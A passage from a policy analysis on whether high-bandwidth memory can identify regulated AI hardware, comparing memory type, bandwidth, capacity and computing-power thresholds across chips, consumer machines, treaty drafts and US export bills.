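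Data centers also contain HBM in machines that weren't built for AI. Fujitsu's A64FX processor, which powers the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, has 32 GB of HBM2, and Intel sold a server CPU, the Xeon Max, with 64 GB of HBM2E. Some networking chips use HBM to hold traffic waiting to be sent. BIS wrote its license exception with such legitimate uses in mind. HBM capacity would help distinguish some of these chips from modern AI chips, but the regulator would then be relying on more than memory type.

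Future phone memory may make HBM and LPDDR even harder to distinguish. In February 2025, Samsung presented plans to put a low-power memory with many more connections than LPDDR, a type the press often calls "mobile HBM", in phones from 2028. Samsung's target was more than 200 GB/s, about two and a half times what phone memory delivers now. In a package the size of a typical LPDDR5X, 200 GB/s gives a bandwidth density of about 1.15 GB/s per square millimeter, well below the HBM threshold. A package smaller than 100 mm², which is plausible in a phone, would cross the threshold.

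If phone makers adopt this memory, regulators will have to decide whether it counts as HBM. Including it could make hundreds of millions of phones look like AI hardware, but excluding it by name could let a manufacturer use the same technology in an AI chip.

### How soon capable models reach consumer hardware

Memory type could still mark the AI hardware that matters to a regulator if machines without HBM couldn't do anything that worried the regulator. Whether they can depends on what the regulator is worried about. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack needs to run only one copy of it, while a company that serves millions of people or trains a new leading model needs far more hardware.

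For private use, the evidence is against the premise. Epoch AI compared the best models of their time with open models small enough to run on one top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, which has no HBM. The small models matched the leading ones of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI used four measures, and its data end in August 2025. These examples come from its data:

| Measure | Small open model | Score | Earlier leading model | Score | Gap (months) |
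|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | 74 | OpenAI o1, December 2024 | 75 | 7 |
| Artificial Analysis index, a mix of tests | Qwen3 30B-A3B, July 2025 | 53 | OpenAI o1, December 2024 | 52 | 8 |
| LMArena, ratings by users | Qwen3 30B-A3B, July 2025 | 1,382 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 1,367 | 9 |

Models with similar ratings can differ greatly in size. Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, got a slightly higher LMArena rating than the original GPT-4, from a year earlier. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, 67 times as many as Gemma. At 4 bits per parameter, GPT-4 would have needed 900 GB of memory, while Gemma needs less than 14 GB.

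Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer than benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares open models of all sizes with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. If the same difference of about four months applies to small models, Epoch AI's range becomes 10 to 16 months. This is a loose extrapolation, since small models may depend on tuning more than large ones.

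The data may also be out of date. Models changed a great deal between August 2025 and December 2026, and the lag on consumer hardware could have grown or shrunk. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes the finding as a lag of a year or less, and a more precise estimate is probably not justified now.

Unified-memory machines should do somewhat better than a gaming card, at least on capability, because they can hold larger models. They still can't run the best open models, which were about three months behind the closed ones in Raschka's December comparison. The models they can run are therefore probably further behind the closed ones than the best open models are, but not as far behind as those on a single gaming card.

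A year's delay can still be valuable. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, its developer and others have some months to fix them before anyone with a gaming card can run a similarly capable one. But the delay depends on how long developers take to make small models as good as large ones and on their decisions to publish the weights, not on the type of memory in the user's computer.

A better defense of the argument is that consumer hardware depends on data centers for its models. In Epoch AI's data, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 47 on the science test in September 2024. A few months later, DeepSeek trained a model of the same size and family on answers from its much larger R1, and it scored 62. Someone with a gaming card benefited from R1 without being able to run it, but only because DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia data-center chips with HBM. Restrictions on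 those chips could slow the arrival of new models on every kind of computer.

That reply justifies paying attention to training hardware, but it doesn't address models that are already public. Anyone with a copy can run it for as long as their computer works, and a rule about memory can't remove that copy.

### Serving millions of users and training new models

CSIS gives an economic reason why large operators need HBM. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a big data center may have 100,000 of them, so a company can't afford to let them sit idle 90% of the time while they wait for data. This argument is convincing for a fast, expensive processor that does every part of the job, but a company can also avoid the waste by pairing slower memory with a cheaper processor, or by using a chip only for prefill, as Huawei does with the 950PR.

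Desktop machines could serve many users, but replacing data-center chips on a large scale would be difficult. By the earlier estimates, an H100 with a full batch of users produces about nine times as many tokens as an M5 Ultra. Nine of the cheapest M5 Ultra Macs cost about $49,500, which is more than an H100 but not vastly more. To replace 100,000 H100s, a company would need 900,000 Macs with 86 million GB of memory, and Apple has struggled to supply far fewer during the current shortage. The company would also have to find space for the Macs and keep them running. These practical barriers would fall if a manufacturer put similar chips in racks, as Qualcomm has done.

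Training is a stronger case for the premise. Suppose someone connects 1,000 M5 Ultra machines to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At full speed, the calculation alone takes about 75 days, or 1.7 seconds per step with 4 million tokens in each step. But after each step, the machines also have to combine their gradients, which are used to update the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 16 GB, and a common method of combining them requires each machine to send about twice that amount. This takes nearly 26 seconds over 10-gigabit Ethernet, so the machines would spend 94% of their time waiting, and training would take more than three years.

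A developer can reduce this delay by having the machines exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of processors trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 26-second delay would average only about 0.05 seconds per step. Each Mac would have to hold the complete training state, 128 GB for this model, so the 96 GB version would not have enough memory. Researchers have mostly tested such methods on a modest number of powerful groups, and a model trained across a thousand separate desktops would probably learn less from each token.

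Even with a perfect network, this cluster of a thousand M5 Ultras would be too slow to train a leading model. It would need about 28 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold California uses to identify frontier models.

A regulator who cares only about training leading models could reasonably ignore desktop machines without HBM, but not data-center machines without it. Cerebras customers have trained language models on systems that keep the weights in ordinary DRAM and flash in separate cabinets, and the Rubin CPX would have calculated faster than the HBM chip it was meant to accompany.

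### Checking which memory a machine contains

The simplest way for an inspector with physical access to a machine to identify its memory is to look up the part number. Software can also report the width of the memory bus, which is 6,144 bits on an H200 and 256 bits on Strix Halo, but an owner who controls the software could falsify this. With the cooler off, HBM stacks are often visible as small rectangles of silicon right beside the processor. If a metal lid covers them, an X-ray can show the stacked dies.

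A speed test, in which an inspector times how long the processor takes to read a large block of memory, is less useful because it measures bandwidth rather than memory type. By that test alone, the M5 Ultra would look more like an HBM machine than the Radeon VII, which does use HBM.

Physical inspection also requires access to the data center, and a regulator can't learn much about the memory from a cloud customer. Purchase records are more practical. Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM, so a regulator could ask them to report where each shipment goes and compare the total with the number of finished chips. No similar count would work for LPDDR, because phone makers buy so much of it. The ability to track shipments is probably the best argument for using HBM to mark AI hardware, though it grows weaker as Chinese companies that don't report to US regulators make more of their own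 HBM.

A smuggling case shows both the value and the difficulty of checking for memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, according to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors. The finished chips appeared to comply with US rules, and buyers in China could easily remove the memory. The chips would have passed an inspection of processing speed alone, but an inspector looking for HBM would have noticed that a weak processor had expensive memory stacks it didn't need.

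Revenue at the companies involved in this trade has returned to normal, so SemiAnalysis thinks the trade has stopped. AI Frontiers wants BIS to warn chipmakers and packaging companies about orders that would make HBM easy to remove, and Congress to reward people who report smuggling.

Agreeing on what an inspector should look for is also becoming harder. Qualcomm's AI250 will use a design the company calls High Bandwidth Compute, which combines memory and computing circuits in a single three-dimensional stack. Qualcomm presents it as a competitor to HBM and claims six times as much bandwidth per watt. An inspector might find no separate stacks beside the processor, even though the chip has stacked memory with far more bandwidth than HBM provides today. Qualcomm expects to send out samples in mid-2027 and plans a faster version for 2028.

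Names won't resolve such cases. Huawei and Epoch AI disagree about whether the 950PR contains HBM, so a customs officer can't be expected to tell at a glance.

### What it costs to design without HBM

A company can't replace the HBM in an existing chip with LPDDR. The circuits that communicate with memory are part of the processor's silicon and work with particular kinds of memory, so the company has to design a new version of the chip, which usually takes years. Nvidia could make the RTX 5090D V2 quickly because it kept the same type of memory and only had to reduce the amount.

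The performance lost by using LPDDR instead of HBM depends on what the chip does, and it is high for decode. Matching the H200's 4,800 GB/s would take about 70 of the common LPDDR5X packages described earlier. They would cover roughly 12,000 mm², compared with about 730 mm² for six stacks of HBM3E, and the processor would need about 4,500 data connections along its edges.

SRAM avoids the shortage of bandwidth but takes a lot of silicon. A first-generation Groq chip holds 0.23 GB, so storing a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (35 GB) takes more than 150 chips. One Cerebras processor can hold the model, but its area is about 46,000 mm², nearly 60 times that of an H100. Companies pay for this much silicon to get very fast answers, but it would be an expensive way to avoid a rule about HBM.

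Leaving HBM out of a prefill chip has almost no downside and may even be a net gain, because the designer saves the price of HBM and gives up bandwidth the chip would hardly use. Nvidia chose GDDR7 for the Rubin CPX for commercial reasons, when no regulator had given it a reason to avoid HBM. A rule that made HBM chips harder to sell would encourage more companies to split the work this way, using HBM only in the chips that handle decode.

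The rule still limits a company that gives up HBM to avoid attention and ends up with a slower decode chip, but the regulator may no longer notice that chip. Even if memory type identified AI hardware accurately when the rule began, it could miss a growing share within a few years, about the time it takes to bring a new design to market.

### A necessary mark, a sufficient mark or a statistical sign

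Some of the AI hardware that matters to regulators contains no HBM, so they can't rely on HBM to identify all of it. Even a regulator concerned only with data centers would miss chips from Cerebras and Groq, and probably the Ascend 950PR. One who also cares about private use of capable models would miss ordinary gaming cards too.

HBM is not a sufficient mark of important AI hardware, since the Radeon VII, the 2020 MacBook Pro, networking chips and some scientific processors also contain it. It comes closer to being a sufficient mark than a necessary one, because most of the consumer exceptions are old and have little memory.

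As a statistical sign, HBM is much more useful, and a simple calculation shows how far to trust it. Suppose 95% of data-center AI chips contain HBM, and only one in a thousand other processors does. These are illustrative figures, not measurements. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the two rates:

- Finding HBM multiplies the odds that a processor is a data-center AI chip by 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950.
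- Finding no HBM multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.999, or about 1/20.

If the inspector starts with even odds that a chip is an AI chip, finding HBM raises the probability to 99.9%, and finding none lowers it to about 5%. If only half the AI chips contain HBM, as may be true of Huawei's, finding HBM is still strong evidence, but finding none lowers the probability only to 33%.

The strength of HBM as evidence also depends on how common data-center AI chips are in the hardware being inspected. In a warehouse of used electronics where one processor in 10,000 is a data-center AI chip, a processor with HBM would have only about a 9% chance of being one. In a shipment of new server parts, nearly every processor with HBM would be an AI chip. HBM is therefore a good reason to examine a shipment or data center more closely, especially a new one, but a regulator shouldn't clear hardware just because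 it has none.

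## Other measures that could mark AI hardware

If a regulator can't identify the hardware that matters by HBM alone, it could look instead at how much memory a machine has, how fast it reads that memory or how fast it calculates. The right choice depends on the regulator's goal.

BIS wrote the HBM control to deny China parts for AI chips. Memory type works well for this purpose because it lets a regulator identify a component that foreign chipmakers need and can't easily make. Computing speed doesn't help, because a memory stack shipped alone has no total processing performance (TPP).

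A government might instead want to count the computing power available for large training runs. The total TPP that one owner controls is a better measure of this than the TPP of each chip, because training depends mainly on calculation, which adds up across chips. A per-chip limit is easier to enforce, but a company can buy thousands of chips that fall just below it.

To limit who can privately run a capable model, a regulator has to look at the memory capacity and bandwidth of individual machines. One machine may be enough, so someone with very little total computing power could still run such a model.

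### Five measures applied to six products

The LPDDR accelerator in the table is a hypothetical data-center card with 768 GB of memory, like Qualcomm's AI200, the M5 Ultra's bandwidth, and half the H200's computing speed. The phone has roughly the specifications of an expensive current model. The last column gives the number of units one owner would need to exceed the total TPP of sixteen Nvidia H100s, a limit from a proposed treaty.

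| Product | Memory type | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Capacity (GB) | Estimated TPP | Units to exceed 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 4,800 | 141 | 15,800 | 17 |
| LPDDR accelerator | LPDDR5X | 1,229 | 768 | 7,900 | 33 |
| RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | 1,792 | 32 | 6,700 | 38 |
| M5 Ultra | LPDDR5X | 1,229 | 512 | 2,400 | 106 |
| Strix Halo | LPDDR5X | 256 | 128 | 1,480 | 172 |
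| Phone | LPDDR5X | 80 | 16 | 400 | 633 |

To find a measure's errors, a regulator first has to decide which products it ought to cover:

- For parts, only the H200 should count. Its memory is scarce in China and standard in leading AI chips.
- For training, the H200, the LPDDR accelerator and the RTX 5090 should count, because a developer could reasonably install any of them by the thousand.
- For private use, a product should count if it can hold gpt-oss-120b, which takes 71 GB in 4-bit form. The H200, the LPDDR accelerator, the M5 Ultra and Strix Halo can.

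The next table shows where each measure misclassifies hardware. The 80 GB capacity limit is that of the H100, and the bandwidth and TPP limits come from US export policy.

| Measure | Parts for AI chips | Large training runs | Private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains HBM | no errors | misses LPDDR accelerator, RTX 5090 | misses LPDDR accelerator, M5 Ultra, Strix Halo |
| DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more | wrongly includes RTX 5090 | misses LPDDR accelerator | wrongly includes RTX 5090; misses LPDDR accelerator, M5 Ultra, Strix Halo |
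| Capacity of 80 GB or more | wrongly includes LPDDR accelerator, M5 Ultra, Strix Halo | wrongly includes M5 Ultra, Strix Halo; misses RTX 5090 | no errors |
| TPP of 4,800 or more | wrongly includes LPDDR accelerator, RTX 5090 | no errors | wrongly includes RTX 5090; misses M5 Ultra, Strix Halo |
| Owner's total above 16 H100s | misses H200 | no errors, if the regulator knows who owns what | misses one of any product |

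No measure works for all three goals, and the good results depend partly on where the limits are set. Capacity looks perfect for private use because gpt-oss-120b needs slightly less than 80 GB. Epoch AI found that models with 30 billion parameters are about a year or less behind the leading ones. A regulator worried about those models would want to cover the RTX 5090 too, but the capacity limit would then have to fall to around 16 GB, which would also cover the phone.

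TPP per chip is also a worse way to identify training hardware than it seems. It covers a single RTX 5090 in a home computer but none of the chips in a room with a thousand M5 Ultras. A measure based on an owner's total TPP would cover the room and exclude the home computer. However, ownership is hard to establish, since a buyer can divide purchases among several companies.

Bandwidth does badly in this comparison, but it is useful for limiting how many people a country's data centers can serve, a goal the table leaves out. The H20 calculates slowly but decodes quickly, so a bandwidth limit covers it when the main TPP limit doesn't. Even for this goal, a small design choice can determine whether a chip is covered. With twice as many memory connections, the LPDDR accelerator would have 2,458 GB/s of bandwidth, well over the limit.

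### Two unusual machines

A computer with 2 TB of memory and a bandwidth of only 100 GB/s, about that of an ordinary desktop PC, could hold Kimi K3, which takes 1,400 GB at 4 bits. But reading the whole memory would take 20 seconds, so a dense model that filled it would produce three tokens a minute.

A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-R1 would be slow but usable. The computer would have to read about 18.5 GB per token, which would limit it to 5.4 tokens per second. At half that speed, it could write nearly 80,000 tokens in eight hours. That is too slow for chat but might be acceptable for writing a long piece of code overnight.

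Limits on HBM or memory bandwidth would not cover this machine. A limit on memory capacity would, but it would also cover many database servers that have as much memory and no connection to AI.

A hypothetical machine with 16 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 5,000 GB/s, slightly more than the H200's, could just fit Qwen3.8-27B and would generate up to about 360 tokens per second. A bandwidth limit would cover this machine but miss a Strix Halo machine, which can run much larger models.

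Eighty-eight of the small machines could together hold Kimi K3 and would have a combined bandwidth of 440,000 GB/s. Ten H200s could hold the same model, but with a combined bandwidth of only 48,000 GB/s. If the links between the small machines were fast enough, the cluster could serve many users. Groq takes a similar approach, with even less memory on each chip.

A regulator concerned with private use could require both properties, for example at least 64 GB of capacity and at least 200 GB/s of bandwidth. That test would cover the M5 Ultra and Strix Halo but exclude both imaginary machines. It would also cover an ordinary server with twelve DDR5 modules like those described at the start, which has 768 GB and 614 GB/s without a GPU. Adding a minimum TPP would exempt many such servers, but each added condition gives manufacturers another threshold they can stay just below to avoid the rule.

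### Treaty proposals that count H100s

Many AI rules set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, so they don't have to define hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the example of the EU AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. For hardware, the paper cites ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, and describes export controls as the enforcement method governments have implemented most fully.

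The most detailed hardware definition outside export law is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that building AI much smarter than people would probably lead to human extinction. The paper's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²².

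They measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each of which is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. In 2025, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer who stayed within the hardware limit would take a long time to break the training limit.

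Scher and colleagues acknowledge that high-bandwidth memory matters for training, but consider operations per second more important. They also see no clear boundary between AI chips and other chips. They would count the computing power of any hardware that can train or run AI models, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

One proposal adds a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total in sixteen H100s, to stop developers from spreading a banned training run across many small clusters. In methods such as DiLoCo, each cluster has to hold a full copy of the training state. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB can hold the training state of a model with 80 billion parameters, so the limit also restricts the size of the model that a group of hidden clusters could easily train.

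For unified-memory machines, the memory limit is much stricter than the computing limit. An owner would need 106 M5 Ultras to exceed the computing limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but three with 512 GB each would exceed the memory limit, with 1,536 GB in total. Those three cost about $67,000 together and have less than half the TPP of one H100. Eleven Strix Halo machines, which cost about $44,000 together, would also exceed the memory limit.

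The draft doesn't define "accelerator memory", so it's unclear whether the three Macs would count. They are over the limit if the term means all the memory the GPU could use. If it means only what the GPU can use under macOS's default setting, they have 1,152 GB and are under the limit until someone changes the setting.

The draft also treats chips as a cluster if they are in the same place. Taken literally, this rule could cover an office where 81 people have phones with 16 GB of memory. Scher and colleagues plan to define AI chips more precisely in an annex. That definition would presumably exclude the phones, but it would then need the kind of distinction they wanted to avoid.

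Another version of the treaty, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents of computing power and has no memory test (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II*). That version would not restrict the Macs, but it would make distributed training somewhat easier to hide.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the computing limits should exclude most household and personal use, and an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The TPP estimates above are roughly consistent with that range. An H100 has 2.4 times the TPP of an RTX 5090, 6.6 times that of an M5 Ultra and almost 11 times that of Strix Halo. Hardly any household would own enough of these consumer devices to reach the limit.

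*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in security features that could enforce an international agreement. Countries could require these features on every chip above some performance threshold, or only for certain buyers and uses. The paper leaves open which chips are relevant to AI, whether gaming cards should be exempt and what counts as a data center, because the answers depend on the agreement's goals and the technology at the time.

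### Definitions in US bills

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by Republican and Democratic senators, would write chip thresholds into law. BIS would have to require a license for exports to China and other countries of concern if a chip met the existing TPP and performance density thresholds, or if it reached any of the three bandwidth limits that Intel reportedly described to its clients in 2025, such as 1,400 GB/s for DRAM. Those bandwidth limits are known from private letters, and the bill would make them public and apply them to every manufacturer.

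The senators excluded products that aren't designed or marketed for data centers. A future Mac with LPDDR6 could therefore exceed 1,400 GB/s without needing a license under the bill. The exclusion would also cover the RTX 5090, though BIS's existing rule would still apply to it. The LPDDR accelerator in the table would need a license because of its TPP, even though its bandwidth is below the limit.

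The bill would also require BIS to refuse every license for some chips, including those with a TPP of 21,000 or more and those first marketed after January 1, 2026, that meet the lower TPP and density thresholds. Memory bandwidth is not a criterion for this mandatory refusal. A new chip with the same specifications as the H20 would need a license because of its memory bandwidth, but BIS could still grant one.

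As of July 2026, senators planned to add the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills to the annual defense bill, according to the news report *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three.

These definitions rely much less on memory capacity than on bandwidth. Under the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), the government would assess the memory capacity of Chinese AI chips along with their bandwidth, power use, manufacturing cost and other properties. The Bureau of Industry and Security already asks license applicants to report memory capacity, but only for DRAM in the same package as the processor. If the LPDDR accelerator's 768 GB were on the circuit board around the processor, the exporter would not have to report any of it.

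### A threshold that follows China's own chips

BIS's thresholds stay fixed until it changes them. In August 2025, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a rolling technical threshold in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under his proposal, American companies could sell China chips that were at most slightly better than the best chip China was making in commercially useful quantities, and the limit would rise as China's chips improved.

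Moolenaar wanted to measure chips by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. He argued that slightly better American chips would keep Chinese customers dependent on US technology, while much better ones would help Chinese AI companies compete. To prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", he also proposed limiting China's total computing power, from both imported and Chinese-made chips, to 10% of America's.

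The *SCALE Act* (2026), which Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, makes the idea more precise. The limit for each product would be at most 110% of the performance of China's best qualifying chip. To qualify, a chip would have to be in regular production, in large enough numbers to meet at least 25% of demand from China and the other countries of concern. If no chip qualified, the government would refuse every license. The bill would also halve the limit on total computing power, to 5% of America's.

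The bandwidth limit would depend heavily on which chip qualified. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950PR, with 1,600 GB/s of bandwidth, to be Huawei's most common AI chip in 2026. If only that chip qualified, the limit would be 1,760 GB/s. If the 910C qualified, with 3,200 GB/s, the limit would be 3,520 GB/s. Huawei's newer 950DT would raise it to 4,400 GB/s, assuming the chip has the 4,000 GB/s of the company's HiZQ memory. Nvidia's H20, at 4,000 GB/s, would fall under the limit only if the 950DT qualified.

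The bill also doesn't specify how to choose the "most capable" chip when one calculates faster and another has faster memory. It is unclear whether a 910C counts as Chinese-made if its processor comes from a Chinese factory and its HBM from South Korea. One of the bill's metrics is "memory capacity bandwidth", which could mean capacity, bandwidth or both.

A rolling threshold also depends on good intelligence about Chinese production. Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated shipments of 805,000. The figures may differ partly because the first covers only chips made in China. Still, an error of that size could decide whether a chip meets the 25% test.

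The bill would have almost no effect on private use. It defines AI hardware as products under 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z entries, plus anything the commerce secretary adds. The M5 Ultra and Strix Halo are outside this definition, and their computing power wouldn't count toward the 5%.

### How fixed thresholds age

A fixed threshold covers more ordinary products as computers improve. If desktop chips doubled in speed every two years, a much slower pace than Apple's recent one, the M5 Ultra's successor would reach a TPP of 4,800 in about two years and Strix Halo's in about three and a half. At the same rate, a single gaming card would match sixteen H100s in a little over ten years. Scher and colleagues think their treaty might have to last for decades, although controls on chip production could slow the improvement of consumer hardware too.

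Raising a threshold to spare new consumer products also exempts older or slower data-center chips. If BIS doubled the TPP limit from 4,800 to 9,600, the limit would no longer cover the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and was one of the main targets of the original 2022 controls. The higher limit would also exempt a new data-center chip with 60% of the H200's computing speed. If the treaty's limit rose from 16 to 32 H100-equivalents, an unmonitored cluster could reach 10²⁴ operations in one year instead of two.

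The exemption for desktop products avoids some of this trade-off, because BIS can keep a low limit for data-center chips while consumer chips improve. But the faster desktop products become, the more a company gains by filling a data center with them.

But algorithms also improve, so a given amount of training produces a more capable model each year, and a limit meant to prevent a certain capability has to fall over time. A limit on memory capacity has the same problem. Because Gemma 2 27B matched GPT-4's user ratings with a small fraction of the memory, a computer with too little memory to be restricted in 2023 could run a GPT-4-class model in 2024 without any new hardware. To keep restricting the same capability, the regulator would have to lower the limit while ordinary computers were gaining memory.

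Updating the limits also takes time. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, BIS couldn't change the technical thresholds until two years after the government had given Congress a required strategy report, and a committee of several agencies would have to approve the change. The SCALE Act would update its limit every year, but the limit could fall only if the commerce secretary identified a specific security threat. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

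### What a low limit would cost ordinary buyers

A regulator would need a TPP limit below about 1,480 to cover Strix Halo by computing speed. That limit would also cover Nvidia's RTX 5070, a gaming card that launched at $549 and has a TPP of nearly 2,000. A memory capacity limit of 100 GB would cover Strix Halo but not the RTX 5070, though it would also cover Macs bought for video editing and a large share of the world's servers.

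The burden would depend on what the rule required. Under an export rule, foreign retailers and companies with offices abroad would need licenses for computers they can now ship freely. A domestic rule would affect far more people. Shops might have to check buyers' identities, owners might have to register their machines, and resales would need a record. Many people buy these computers to keep private documents in their office, and would reasonably object to inspections of how they use them.

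In return, the regulator would get only partial control, because the rule wouldn't affect gaming cards with 32 GB of memory or the computers and models that people already have.

Buyers could also get around a limit on each machine's memory by connecting several smaller machines. Two M5 Ultra Macs with 96 GB each cost about $11,000, and neither would reach a limit of 100 GB. Together they have 192 GB, enough for Qwen3-235B, which doesn't fit in a 128 GB Strix Halo machine. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add up the memory in all the computers a person owns.
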